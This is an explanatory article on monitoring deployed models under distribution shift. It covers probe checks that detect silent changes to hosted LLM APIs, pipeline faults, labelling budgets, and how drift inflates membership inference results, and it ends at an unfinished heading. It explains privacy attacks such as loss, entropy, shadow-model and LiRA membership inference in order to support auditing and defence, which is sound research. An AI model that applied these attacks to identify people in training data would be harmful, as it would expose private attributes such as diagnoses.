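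Some evidence suggests that token probabilities remain informative in large models. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* describes DeepConf, a method that discards attempts at a problem when the model's confidence drops over a stretch of tokens. DeepConf has improved large models' results in competition mathematics, but it chooses among attempts at the same problem, which is different from estimating how accuracy changes when the problems change.

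An operator can test a larger model directly with the procedure that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied to conversations. The lender would gather scored answers to several kinds of customer question, then set aside each kind in turn and estimate its average score from the others. If these estimates are inaccurate, the lender has little reason to trust estimates for new kinds of question.

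## Finding the cause of an alarm

If mean entropy rises on the lender's applications, the cause could be a new version of the model, a broken data feed or a different mix of applicants. Each needs a different response. An operator can work through four questions in order:

1. Has the model changed? Run it on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with earlier ones.
2. Is the data pipeline broken? Look for missing values, out-of-date tables and changed units.
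3. Has the population changed? Compare live inputs with the reference, leaving out any features that a fault has affected.
4. Has the correct answer changed? Compare predictions with new labels.

The first step is to check the model and the pipeline, because a changed model or a broken pipeline can look like a change in the population or in the correct answers. These checks take little effort and need no labels.

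### Fixed probe inputs

A probe is an input that the operator stores and sends to the model repeatedly. The lender could keep 200 old applications and score them every night. New applicants can't affect these scores, so if the scores change, the model or the software around it has changed. If the scores stay the same while entropy rises on live applications, the cause is probably in the data. However, probes can miss a model or software change that affects only other kinds of input.

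The lender can store each probe both as a raw application form and as the list of numbers the model takes as input. If the scores change only for the raw forms, something in the processing that turns a form into those numbers has changed.

Hosted language models are harder to check because their probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Requests that a server processes together affect one another, and providers use many machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, handle this variation with a permutation test. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test then has three steps:

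1. Take ten earlier responses and ten new ones, and average each token's log probability over each set.
2. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
3. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten, many times, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original.

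Suppose two tokens' averages were −0.50 and −1.20 earlier and are −0.56 and −1.10 now. Then S is (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.008, and the model has probably changed.

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The table shows how well three methods separated altered models from originals, and what hourly checks of one model would cost at GPT-4.1 prices.

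| What the method compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their cost.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the models, and 34 of those changes were to models with public weights. In these live checks, they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, instead of using the p-value. The changes remain unexplained. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. At least one change was probably superficial, because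 the token names changed but their probabilities did not.

Only 23 percent of the models reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the response. It searches for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are tied for most likely. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 hosted models changed. One change matched an entry in a provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

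A fault can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If such a fault affects requests at random, one probe has a 16 percent chance of being affected, and the chance that at least one of ten probes is affected is about 83 percent.

### Separating data faults from population change

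*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how a broken pipeline can look like a real change. Its example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some subscribers with their listening records and fills in zeros, but then no more people leave than before. This failure also looks like concept shift, because subscribers with zero recorded activity now leave less often than such subscribers used to.

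An estimate of a model's performance that assumes the wrong cause can be less accurate than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues reweighted old data to match the new activity levels and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of leavers that the model identifies. The estimate was off by 0.01 when listening had really fallen. When the matching had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09.

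Their method recreates both kinds of change on labelled reference data:

1. Use the pipeline's own records to measure each fault. For example, the records might show that the profile lookup failed for 30 percent of live subscribers.
2. Recreate the fault in the reference data by blanking the profiles of 30 percent of subscribers and filling the gaps as the live pipeline does.
3. Reweight the reference subscribers to match the live population, using only data that the faults have not affected.
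4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known labels. This estimates current performance.
5. Undo one fault and repeat. The difference estimates the gain from repairing it.

Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve prediction tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data, and on data about subscribers, trip durations and loans. The populations in these datasets already differed between the reference and live data. The researchers then added six types of fault: missing fields, failed lookups, out-of-date tables, delayed event streams, altered conversions and software updates. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the faults were missing fields or failed lookups.

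| Data | Assume no change | Recreate population change only | Recreate faults only | Recreate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift tasks | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Subscribers | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loans | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Recreating both changes was usually best, but for the F1 score on loans with these faults, assuming no change gave the smallest error. The main tests also assumed that the operator had already identified every fault. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, its errors grew as they hid more.

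They then followed the subscriber model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, while labels took 37 days to arrive. The size of a fault was a poor guide to which one to fix. In week 6 the profile lookup failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, and the most valuable repair was to a changed table of payment types. In week 9 the method correctly identified the best repair, which was to correct the currency units. Without the population weights, the same repair appeared to do slight harm. By week 12, restoring the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

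The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

### Splitting a loss between new inputs and new answers

Once labels arrive, the operator can work out how much of a rise in error comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. In the lender's reference month, half the applicants were easy and half were hard, with default rates of 5 and 40 percent, so the error was 22.5 percent. This month 60 percent of applicants are hard, and the default rates are 10 percent for easy applicants and 45 percent for hard ones.

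- At the old default rates, the new mix would give an error of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 26 percent.
- At the new default rates, the error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 45 = 31 percent.

The new mix of applicants accounts for 3.5 points of the rise, and the changed default rates account for the other 5.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) apply this split to subgroups, because the average loss can be small even when the loss for a few people is large. They test whether either kind of shift has raised the loss by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. If so, they test whether a change in a few input variables could explain the increase.

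### What feature attributions add

A feature attribution is the amount that one input contributes to a prediction. Shapley values, a common type, add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Attributions can reveal changes that cancel out in the model's output, such as when high earners with heavy debts replace the lender's modest earners with few debts.

| | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts | Prediction |
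|---|---|---|---|
| Modest earner, few debts | +2.5 points | −20 points | 5% |
| High earner, heavy debts | −30 points | +12.5 points | 5% |

The prediction and its entropy are the same in both rows, but the attributions are very different. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) detects such changes by training a simple classifier to tell reference attributions from live ones. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the attributions have not detectably changed. If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's weights suggest which features are responsible.

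In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues changed the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's distribution. With 50,000 samples, KS tests on the separate features detected nothing, while tests on the attributions detected an overwhelming difference. Attributions also did not respond to a shift in a feature that had no bearing on the answer, though a test on the inputs would have flagged it. Using US census data, Mougan and colleagues applied a model of 2014 commuting times in California to 2018 data from other places. Attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

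This helps an operator decide where to look, but a feature can stand out either because its data feed is broken or because the population has changed. Mougan and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect concept shift or predict how much accuracy has fallen.

### Reading the signals together

The signals must come from the same batch of inputs, so the lender should not compare this month's entropy with the error rate on last year's loans. For each combination of signals, the table lists the causes to investigate and the supporting evidence.

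| Signals | Causes to investigate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe outputs change | New model, settings or serving software | Experiments by Chauvin and colleagues |
| Probes steady, missing values rise | Broken pipeline | Experiments by Leest and colleagues with simulated faults |
| Error rises, entropy flat | Concept shift, or confident mistakes on new inputs | Experiments with changed labels for concept shift; reasoning for confident mistakes |
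| Error rises, entropy falls | Unfamiliar inputs far from the class boundaries | Lee's supply-chain tests |
| Entropy rises, error flat | Harmless population change | Experiments show that harmless shifts can trigger entropy alarms |
| Flip rate rises, entropy flat | Sensor noise, tampering, or a change in how the monitor alters inputs | Reasoning; Kalita and Singh's tests on single images give only indirect support |
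| Attributions change, predictions flat | Input changes that cancel out | Simulations by Mougan and colleagues |

These are starting points, because two causes can occur together and hide each other's effects. A "flat" signal may also just mean that the test was too weak to detect a change.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares monitoring tools on satellite and aerial images. Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks to classify scenes in one image collection and applied them to two others, AID and UCMerced. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points on AID and by 7 to 14 on UCMerced. On both, a vision transformer lost the least accuracy and the smallest network, ResNet-18, lost the most.

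Two open-source tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, then compared the networks' internal features in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally made detection more likely, but the benefit depended on the test. With ResNet-18 on UCMerced, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which compares whole distributions, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected it rarely in small windows and more often in large ones. The same detector could also behave differently with a different network or image collection. These results cover only shifted windows, so they don't measure how many false alarms each test would raise.

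Single images gave weaker evidence. ResNet-18's confidence separated the original images from UCMerced images with an AUROC of only 0.72. An operator who finds no change in a small window should therefore try a larger one, or another test, before ruling out a cause.

### Choosing a response

The operator has five main options:

- Wait, if the estimated loss is within the tolerance and mistakes are easy to reverse.
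- Label a sample, if the loss could be serious and its size is uncertain.
- Repair the pipeline, if recreating the fault on reference data shows that a repair would help.
- Recalibrate, if the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low.
- Retrain, if the correct answers have changed or new kinds of cases have arrived, and enough recent labels are available.

Retraining requires new reference data and alarm thresholds, and it can change the privacy risk to people in the training data. It can also make the model worse on its original population. *TRACE* (2026) divides this drop in performance into parts due to the data shift, the change in the model and ordinary generalisation error.

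Some systems adjust a model automatically as data arrive, which can reduce its accuracy. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one such adjustment on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches. Applying it to every batch lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Applying it only to batches where it reduced mistakes on three labelled images raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or 1.8 with the labelled images left out.

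Labels can settle whether accuracy has really fallen. The hospital's classifier had an error rate of 10 percent, and doctors can label new scans without a long wait. If the error is now 15 percent, how many randomly chosen scans do they need to label? Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the suspected one. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of confirming a real drop, the approximate number is

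n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here that is ((1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357) / 0.05)², or about 250 labels. The number depends on the question:

| What the operator wants to confirm | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% | 250 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of confirming it | 360 |
| Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.5% | 450 |
| Accuracy is below 85%, when it is really 82% | 920 |

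The last row is for a hospital that tolerates a loss of 5 points and wants evidence that the loss is larger than that. All four figures are calculated as if the old error rate were known exactly. If the hospital estimated it from 1,000 scans, the first figure rises by about a third.

An operator needs fewer labels if they label likely mistakes more often and give each of them less weight in the average. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) does this within groups of similar inputs. On credit data where the model was wrong 19 percent of the time, the method was 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling, so about 320 labels could replace 450 randomly chosen ones. On handwritten digits, where only 1 percent of predictions were wrong, it was about nine times as efficient.

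Without these weights, the estimate would be biased in the same way as one from selective labels. Zhang and colleagues show that biased labelling can also distort the choice between two versions of a model. When the labelled cases favour the worse version, adding more of them makes the operator more likely to choose it.

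## Why data shift can look like a privacy leak

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It uses the same three signals as a shift monitor, so a change in live data can look like a change in privacy risk. Membership is sensitive when the people in the training data have something private in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns the diagnosis.

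These attacks are possible because a model often predicts the records it trained on (members) better than other records from the same source (non-members).

### How the three signals indicate membership

The simplest attack uses prediction error. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Yeom and colleagues. The attacker takes the probability p that the model gave to a record's correct label, calculates the loss, −log p, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, a record whose correct label received 95 percent has a loss of 0.05, so the attacker guesses "member". At 80 percent, the loss is 0.22 and the guess is "non-member".

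A second attack guesses "member" when predictive entropy is low. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, point out that entropy ignores the correct label, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer. Their modified entropy takes the label into account. If p_y is the probability of the correct class,

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − (sum over every other class i of p_i log(1 − p_i))

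The prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an ordinary entropy of 0.39 nats whichever class is correct, but M is 0.016 if the first class is correct and 4.92 if the second is.

Song and Mittal tested the attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. On records of places that people had visited, the attack using modified entropy was right 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for ordinary entropy. The model in that test misclassified about 40 percent of non-members, and modified entropy could use those mistakes because it takes the correct label into account. On a set of photographs, where the model misclassified only 17 percent of non-members, the two attacks were almost equally accurate, at 73.6 and 73.3 percent.

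To set the thresholds, the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target model built on similar data. The attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, so they can look for the threshold that best separates those records from the rest.

Label-only attacks use perturbation sensitivity. The attacker sees only the predicted label but can submit altered copies of a record and count how many keep that label. A stable prediction suggests that the record was in the training data, especially if the developers also trained the model on altered copies. Carlini and colleagues found that querying such copies considerably improved their own attack. Adding random noise to a record and measuring the change in loss was less useful. Even with 100 queries per record, it did not help identify members when the attacker had to keep false positives rare.

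A single threshold for all records has a serious weakness, because some records are easier to predict than others. An easy photograph can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on a model that classified small photographs with 92 percent accuracy. The attack was right 60 percent of the time overall. Among the 1 percent of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker would be surest of membership, it was right only 48 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss, it correctly identified every photograph as a non-member.

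In their alternative, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many shadow models, half with a given record and half without it, and checks which half's results on that record are more like the target model's. When only one non-member in 1,000 was misidentified as a member, LiRA identified 8.4 percent of members on the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the loss attack identified almost none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found that LiRA was much weaker against models trained with standard measures to prevent overfitting.

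### An experiment with drifted data

Na, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Witnessing Erosion of Membership Inference Defenses*, argue that distribution shift, which they call data drift, makes membership inference more dangerous. They reason that attacks succeed when a model does better on its training data than on other data, so drift should help the attacker because it widens that gap. The 13 defence papers they reviewed all used random data splits, so none had tested a defence under drift.

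Na and colleagues created drift in six datasets. Two contained photographs of faces. They trained one model to classify race using photographs of people over 20, then tested it on younger people. They trained another to classify age using photographs that left out one racial group, then tested it on that group. The drift was artificial in the other four datasets, which were CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, MNIST digits and Adult Income. Researchers normally prepare such data by subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. Na and colleagues added 0.4 to the standard deviation before dividing, which pulls every value towards the average and lowers an image's contrast.

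They ran four attacks, which guessed "member" if the model's prediction was correct, if its confidence in the correct label was high, if its entropy was low, or if its modified entropy was low. They tried each attack on models with five defences:

- early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its data too closely
- dropout during training
- stacking several models
- training against a simulated attacker
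- MemGuard, which adds noise to the model's output.

All five setups included early stopping. The table shows how often each attack was right, as a percentage averaged over the five defences, first without drift and then with it. The last column shows the model's own accuracy.

| Data | Correct prediction | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, race | 52.2 → 59.7 | 53.2 → 59.0 | 50.8 → 54.4 | 53.2 → 59.1 | 71.9 → 56.1 |
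| Faces, age | 51.9 → 51.0 | 52.4 → 61.3 | 50.7 → 58.3 | 52.4 → 60.7 | 66.2 → 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7 → 61.6 | 51.6 → 68.6 | 50.2 → 66.9 | 51.6 → 68.4 | 88.6 → 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.7 → 63.0 | 53.1 → 65.6 | 50.5 → 60.9 | 53.3 → 65.3 | 66.8 → 48.8 |
| MNIST | 50.3 → 53.1 | 50.4 → 82.8 | 50.3 → 82.9 | 50.3 → 82.7 | 98.8 → 92.0 |
| Adult Income | 49.8 → 51.9 | 49.8 → 57.7 | 49.8 → 58.5 | 49.8 → 57.7 | 84.0 → 76.0 |

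Most attacks did little better than guessing when there was no drift. Drift raised 23 of the 24 attack averages, and stronger drift raised them further. None of the five defences gave clearly better protection than the others.

The largest increase was on MNIST, where the entropy attack went from 50.3 to 82.9 percent while the model's accuracy fell only from 98.8 to 92.0 percent. On the age task, the model's accuracy rose, and three of the four attacks still improved. Na and colleagues conclude that drift raises exposure even where accuracy barely falls, so an operator who waits for accuracy to drop may act too late. They recommend updating the model or its defence on a regular schedule.

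### Why the higher scores do not show a leak

In these tests, only the non-members came from drifted data. A fixed model's outputs on its training records don't depend on who applies for a loan this month, so new applicants can't make it reveal more about the old ones. (A model that adapts itself to live data is not fixed, so this argument doesn't cover it.)

The usual definition of membership inference excludes tests in which the training records and the fresh records come from different distributions, because an attacker could succeed by recognising the difference between the two sources. Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a training record or a fresh record from the same distribution.

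*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by defining memorisation as the causal effect of training on a record, which is the difference between the record's score when the model has trained on it and its score when the model has not. A shift between members and non-members confounds this comparison, much as a drug trial would mislead if the treated patients were younger than the untreated ones.

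A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model leaks nothing through its entropy, so attack scores for members and ordinary non-members follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Drifted inputs make the model less certain, which lowers their mean score to −1 but leaves the spread unchanged. If an attacker compares a random member with a random drifted non-member, the difference between their scores has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so the member scores higher 76 percent of the time.

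| Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Members and ordinary non-members | 0.50 |
| Members and drifted non-members | 0.76 |
| Ordinary non-members and drifted non-members | 0.76 |

The last row contains no training records, yet its AUROC is as high as the apparent leak's. An auditor can run this comparison on real data to find out how much of an attack's success could come from drift alone. If drift had instead made the model more certain by the same amount, the AUROC in the last two rows would be 0.24, and the attack would seem to do worse than guessing.

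The results of Na and colleagues fit this explanation. Consider the attack that guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

(accuracy on members + error rate on non-members) / 2

If the members' contribution stays the same, the attack should gain half a percentage point for every point of accuracy the model loses on non-members. The table compares the two changes for the four datasets with artificial drift.

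| Data | Model's accuracy lost | Gain expected from drift alone | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.3 points | 9.7 points | 9.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult Income | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The match is only approximate because the reported gains are averages over five defences. But drift alone can explain about as much improvement as the researchers found, or more. The same reasoning applies to the other attacks, though the model's accuracy doesn't determine the size of their gains. On MNIST, if the thresholds stayed the same, the entropy attack's 32.6-point gain came entirely from the non-members, and the share of them that the attack correctly rejected rose by about 65 percentage points.

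Na and colleagues give much the same explanation under the heading "Drifted Data Emphasize Themselves". They write that drifted inputs produce outputs unlike those for training data and so stand out as outliers do, which lets a threshold separate the two groups more effectively. This explains why the attacks improved even though the information leaked about the model's members did not change.

The proposed defence, MIAdapt, is also consistent with this. It trains a classifier to distinguish training data from drifted data, then adds noise to the model's outputs until the classifier can't tell the two apart. On MNIST, this reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50.2 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for the best of the other defences. But noise that hides drift from an attacker could also hide it from a shift monitor, so an operator using MIAdapt should calculate entropy and confidence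 before adding the noise.

A performance gap between training data and ordinary test data can indicate that a model has memorised its training records. Jebreel and colleagues found that LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of test loss to training loss in this kind of comparison. Drift widens the gap without any memorisation, because it makes the non-training data harder to predict. The original argument is therefore wrong to treat the wider gap as evidence of a privacy leak.

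### The practical risk that could remain

Drift can still help an attacker rule people out. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 loan applications and knows that 100 of them were in the lender's training data, but not which ones. Of the other 900, 450 come from a new group of applicants who get unusual outputs from the model. If the attacker discards those 450, the chance that a remaining application was in the training data rises from 10 percent to 18 percent (100 out of 550).

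The attacker does gain real information this way, but may not need the model to get it. An application's date or region could show just as well that it doesn't belong with the training data. The drift also doesn't help the attacker separate the 100 members from the 450 ordinary non-members.

The information is more sensitive when group membership is itself private. If a model's outputs show that someone resembles the patients in a disease study, they may reveal something about that person's health, whether or not the person took part. *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics* examines how much of an attack's reported accuracy on published health data comes from recognising individuals and how much comes from traits that people with the same disease share.

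Retraining can create a separate risk by adding new records to the training data. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) suggests that a model has to fit the new records closely after a large shift, which makes them easier to identify.

### Guessing membership without querying the model

The same confusion has affected research on language models. Developers often keep their training data secret, so researchers have had to assemble sets of likely members and non-members after training. For example, the WikiMIA test set takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. An attack can therefore score well on it by distinguishing old text from new.

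Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with methods that never query a model. One uses dates in the text, and others use words that are more common among members. These methods beat the best published attack on all eight test sets. The table shows the share of members each approach correctly identified on five of the sets, at a fixed false positive rate.

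| Test set | False accusations allowed | Best published attack | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier papers against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the third row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or a certain conference's formatting command.

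The image captions were a harder case because the people who compiled them had tried to remove such differences. They translated the non-member captions into English and kept a subset that was, on average, hard to distinguish from the member captions. Unusual wording still identified some members.

These results show that researchers can't use the test sets to distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects differences in the text. The published attacks may still have extracted some information from the models. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that the problem extends beyond current test sets, because without properly sampled non-members, nobody can tell how well any attack works in practice, including better future ones.

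In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of the problem by using OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They chose members and non-members with similar word frequencies, and with similar dates and text quality where that information was available. They also discarded any non-member that shared at least 20 percent of its 13-token sequences with the training data. On the resulting test, a classifier that only counted words scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text, so word counts barely distinguished members from non-members. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68.

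They then built a second version with the same non-members but with members that were not matched to them. Na and colleagues changed the non-members instead, but both designs introduce the same confounding. They compared 14 attacks on both versions, and every attack's results changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text. The largest rise in AUROC was 0.42 and the largest reported fall was 0.31.

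Both of those changes occurred on the same collection of web pages about mathematics, where the mismatch also raised the AUROC of plain perplexity by 0.29. The attack whose AUROC fell by 0.31 was Zlib, which compares a text's loss with how much a compression program can shrink it. An auditor using perplexity would have overestimated how much the models leaked, and one using Zlib would have underestimated it. Since the direction of the error depends on both the attack and the text, subtracting a standard allowance for drift wouldn't correct it.

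The matched version also gave strong evidence of memorisation in some data. On a set of school mathematics problems, Zlib scored 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The word-counting classifier scored only 0.52 on the same problems.

### When the attacker's own data differ

There can also be a shift between the target model's training data and the data an attacker uses to build shadow models. How well the attack works without data similar to the target's is a separate question.

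Suppose an attacker's shadow models have an average confidence of 80 percent on non-members, so the attacker sets the threshold for membership at 90 percent. A target model trained on cleaner data might have an average confidence of 95 percent on its own non-members. The attacker would then label most of them as members.

*Assessing Membership Inference Attacks under Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024) tested five differences between the two sets of data: blanked-out patches, jitter, random noise, changes in class frequency and changes in other attributes. Some made attacks more successful and others less, and the same shift could help one type of attack while hindering another. The study therefore doesn't support a general rule that drift increases or reduces exposure.

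*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tested a similar mismatch by using shadow models trained on one collection of photographs, CINIC-10, to attack models trained on another, CIFAR-10. The mismatch affected every attack, but the paper's own method, RMIA, performed better than LiRA, with an AUROC up to 25 percent higher when each used two shadow models.

Most published tests ignore this difficulty. *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Heterogeneous Data Setups* notes that researchers commonly draw the attacker's and the target's data from the same distribution, which is convenient but rarely realistic. Even when the distributions match, thresholds from shadow models may not suit the target. Jebreel and colleagues gave the attacker matching data but not the target's membership labels, and assumed that at most 10 percent of candidate records were members. The share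 of "member" guesses that were correct often fell from nearly 100 percent to much less.

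## Measuring privacy exposure as data and models change

Drift can raise a membership attack's score even when nothing has leaked, so an auditor must correct for it when the non-members have drifted from the training data. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much the lender's classifier reveals about the people in its training data. The lender supplies some of the training applications, but the only available non-members are this year's applicants, who differ from the earlier ones.

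The easiest solution is for the lender to set aside a random sample of applications before training and never train on it. The regulator then has non-members from the right distribution and needs no correction. Two methods published in 2026 are for cases where the lender did not do this.

### What a privacy audit bounds

Both methods build on differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, a procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results E,

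P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. If the odds start even and ε = 1, an attacker's guess is right at most 73 percent of the time.

The experiments report a related parameter, μ, from Gaussian differential privacy. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling whether it used a particular record is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with a false positive rate of α must then miss at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ) of members, the records the procedure used, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker can be right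 at most 60 percent of the time if μ is 0.5, 69 percent if it is 1 and 84 percent if it is 2.

An audit runs a membership attack and finds the largest μ that the attack's success rules out, which is a lower bound on exposure. A bound of zero doesn't show that a model is private, because the attack may have been weak.

### Treating the shift as a separate leak

Most audits retrain the model many times, or train it once with a random choice of which test records to include. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, need neither. Their method has four steps:

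1. Collect known members and known non-members.
2. Run an attack that guesses "member" or "non-member" for the records it is surest about and abstains on the rest.
3. Estimate each record's propensity, which is the probability that it is a member given its features alone. The estimate must not use the audited model's outputs, or real leakage would look like drift.
4. Correct the attack's results for what the features already reveal.

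They offer two corrections. The global one assumes that every record is as revealing as the most revealing one. Suppose the regulator has equal numbers of members and non-members, and all propensities are between 20 and 80 percent. The features alone can then multiply the odds of a right guess by up to 4. If the attack's success shows that the features and model together multiply the odds by at least 12, the model must account for a factor of at least 3, so ε is at least log 3, or about 1.1.

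The pointwise correction adjusts each guess separately. An application with a propensity of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1. If the model can at most double those odds, to 8 to 1, a guess of "member" is right at most 89 percent of the time. The method randomly discards a quarter of such guesses, so at most 0.89 × 0.75 = 67 percent of them are both right and kept, which is also the limit for the same model when there is no shift. The version for μ is stricter. It keeps every guess at a propensity of 50 percent, a quarter of them at 80 percent and about one in a hundred at 99 percent.

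Cebere and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-small, an old 124-million-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Another model generated the non-member passages. The table shows the lower bounds on μ at three points in training. The corrected figures are ranges because the researchers estimated the propensities in six ways.

| Passes through the training data | No correction | Pointwise correction |
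|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

Ignoring the shift more than doubled the apparent leak in every row. The corrected bound still rose with training. Drift can't explain the rise, because the members and non-members were the same each time. In a simulation where the true μ was 0.67, the uncorrected bound eventually exceeded it as the shift grew. Both corrected bounds stayed below it, but the global correction quickly lost the power to detect any leak.

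The guarantee requires reliable membership labels, independent records and propensities that are either exact or err towards attributing too much to the shift. Nobody can verify the last condition, so the researchers re-estimate the propensities 600 times on resampled data and report a low value from the resulting bounds. This value is only approximately valid. They also recommend publishing the propensity model so that critics can look for differences between the groups that it missed.

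Even an ordinary test set may need this correction. In a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could distinguish the training images from the supposedly matching test images with an AUROC of up to 0.85. The collection also contains near-identical frames of the same animal, which propensities cannot correct for. If one frame is a member and the next is a non-member, the model treats them alike and the audit can miss memorisation.

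### Why some audits are impossible

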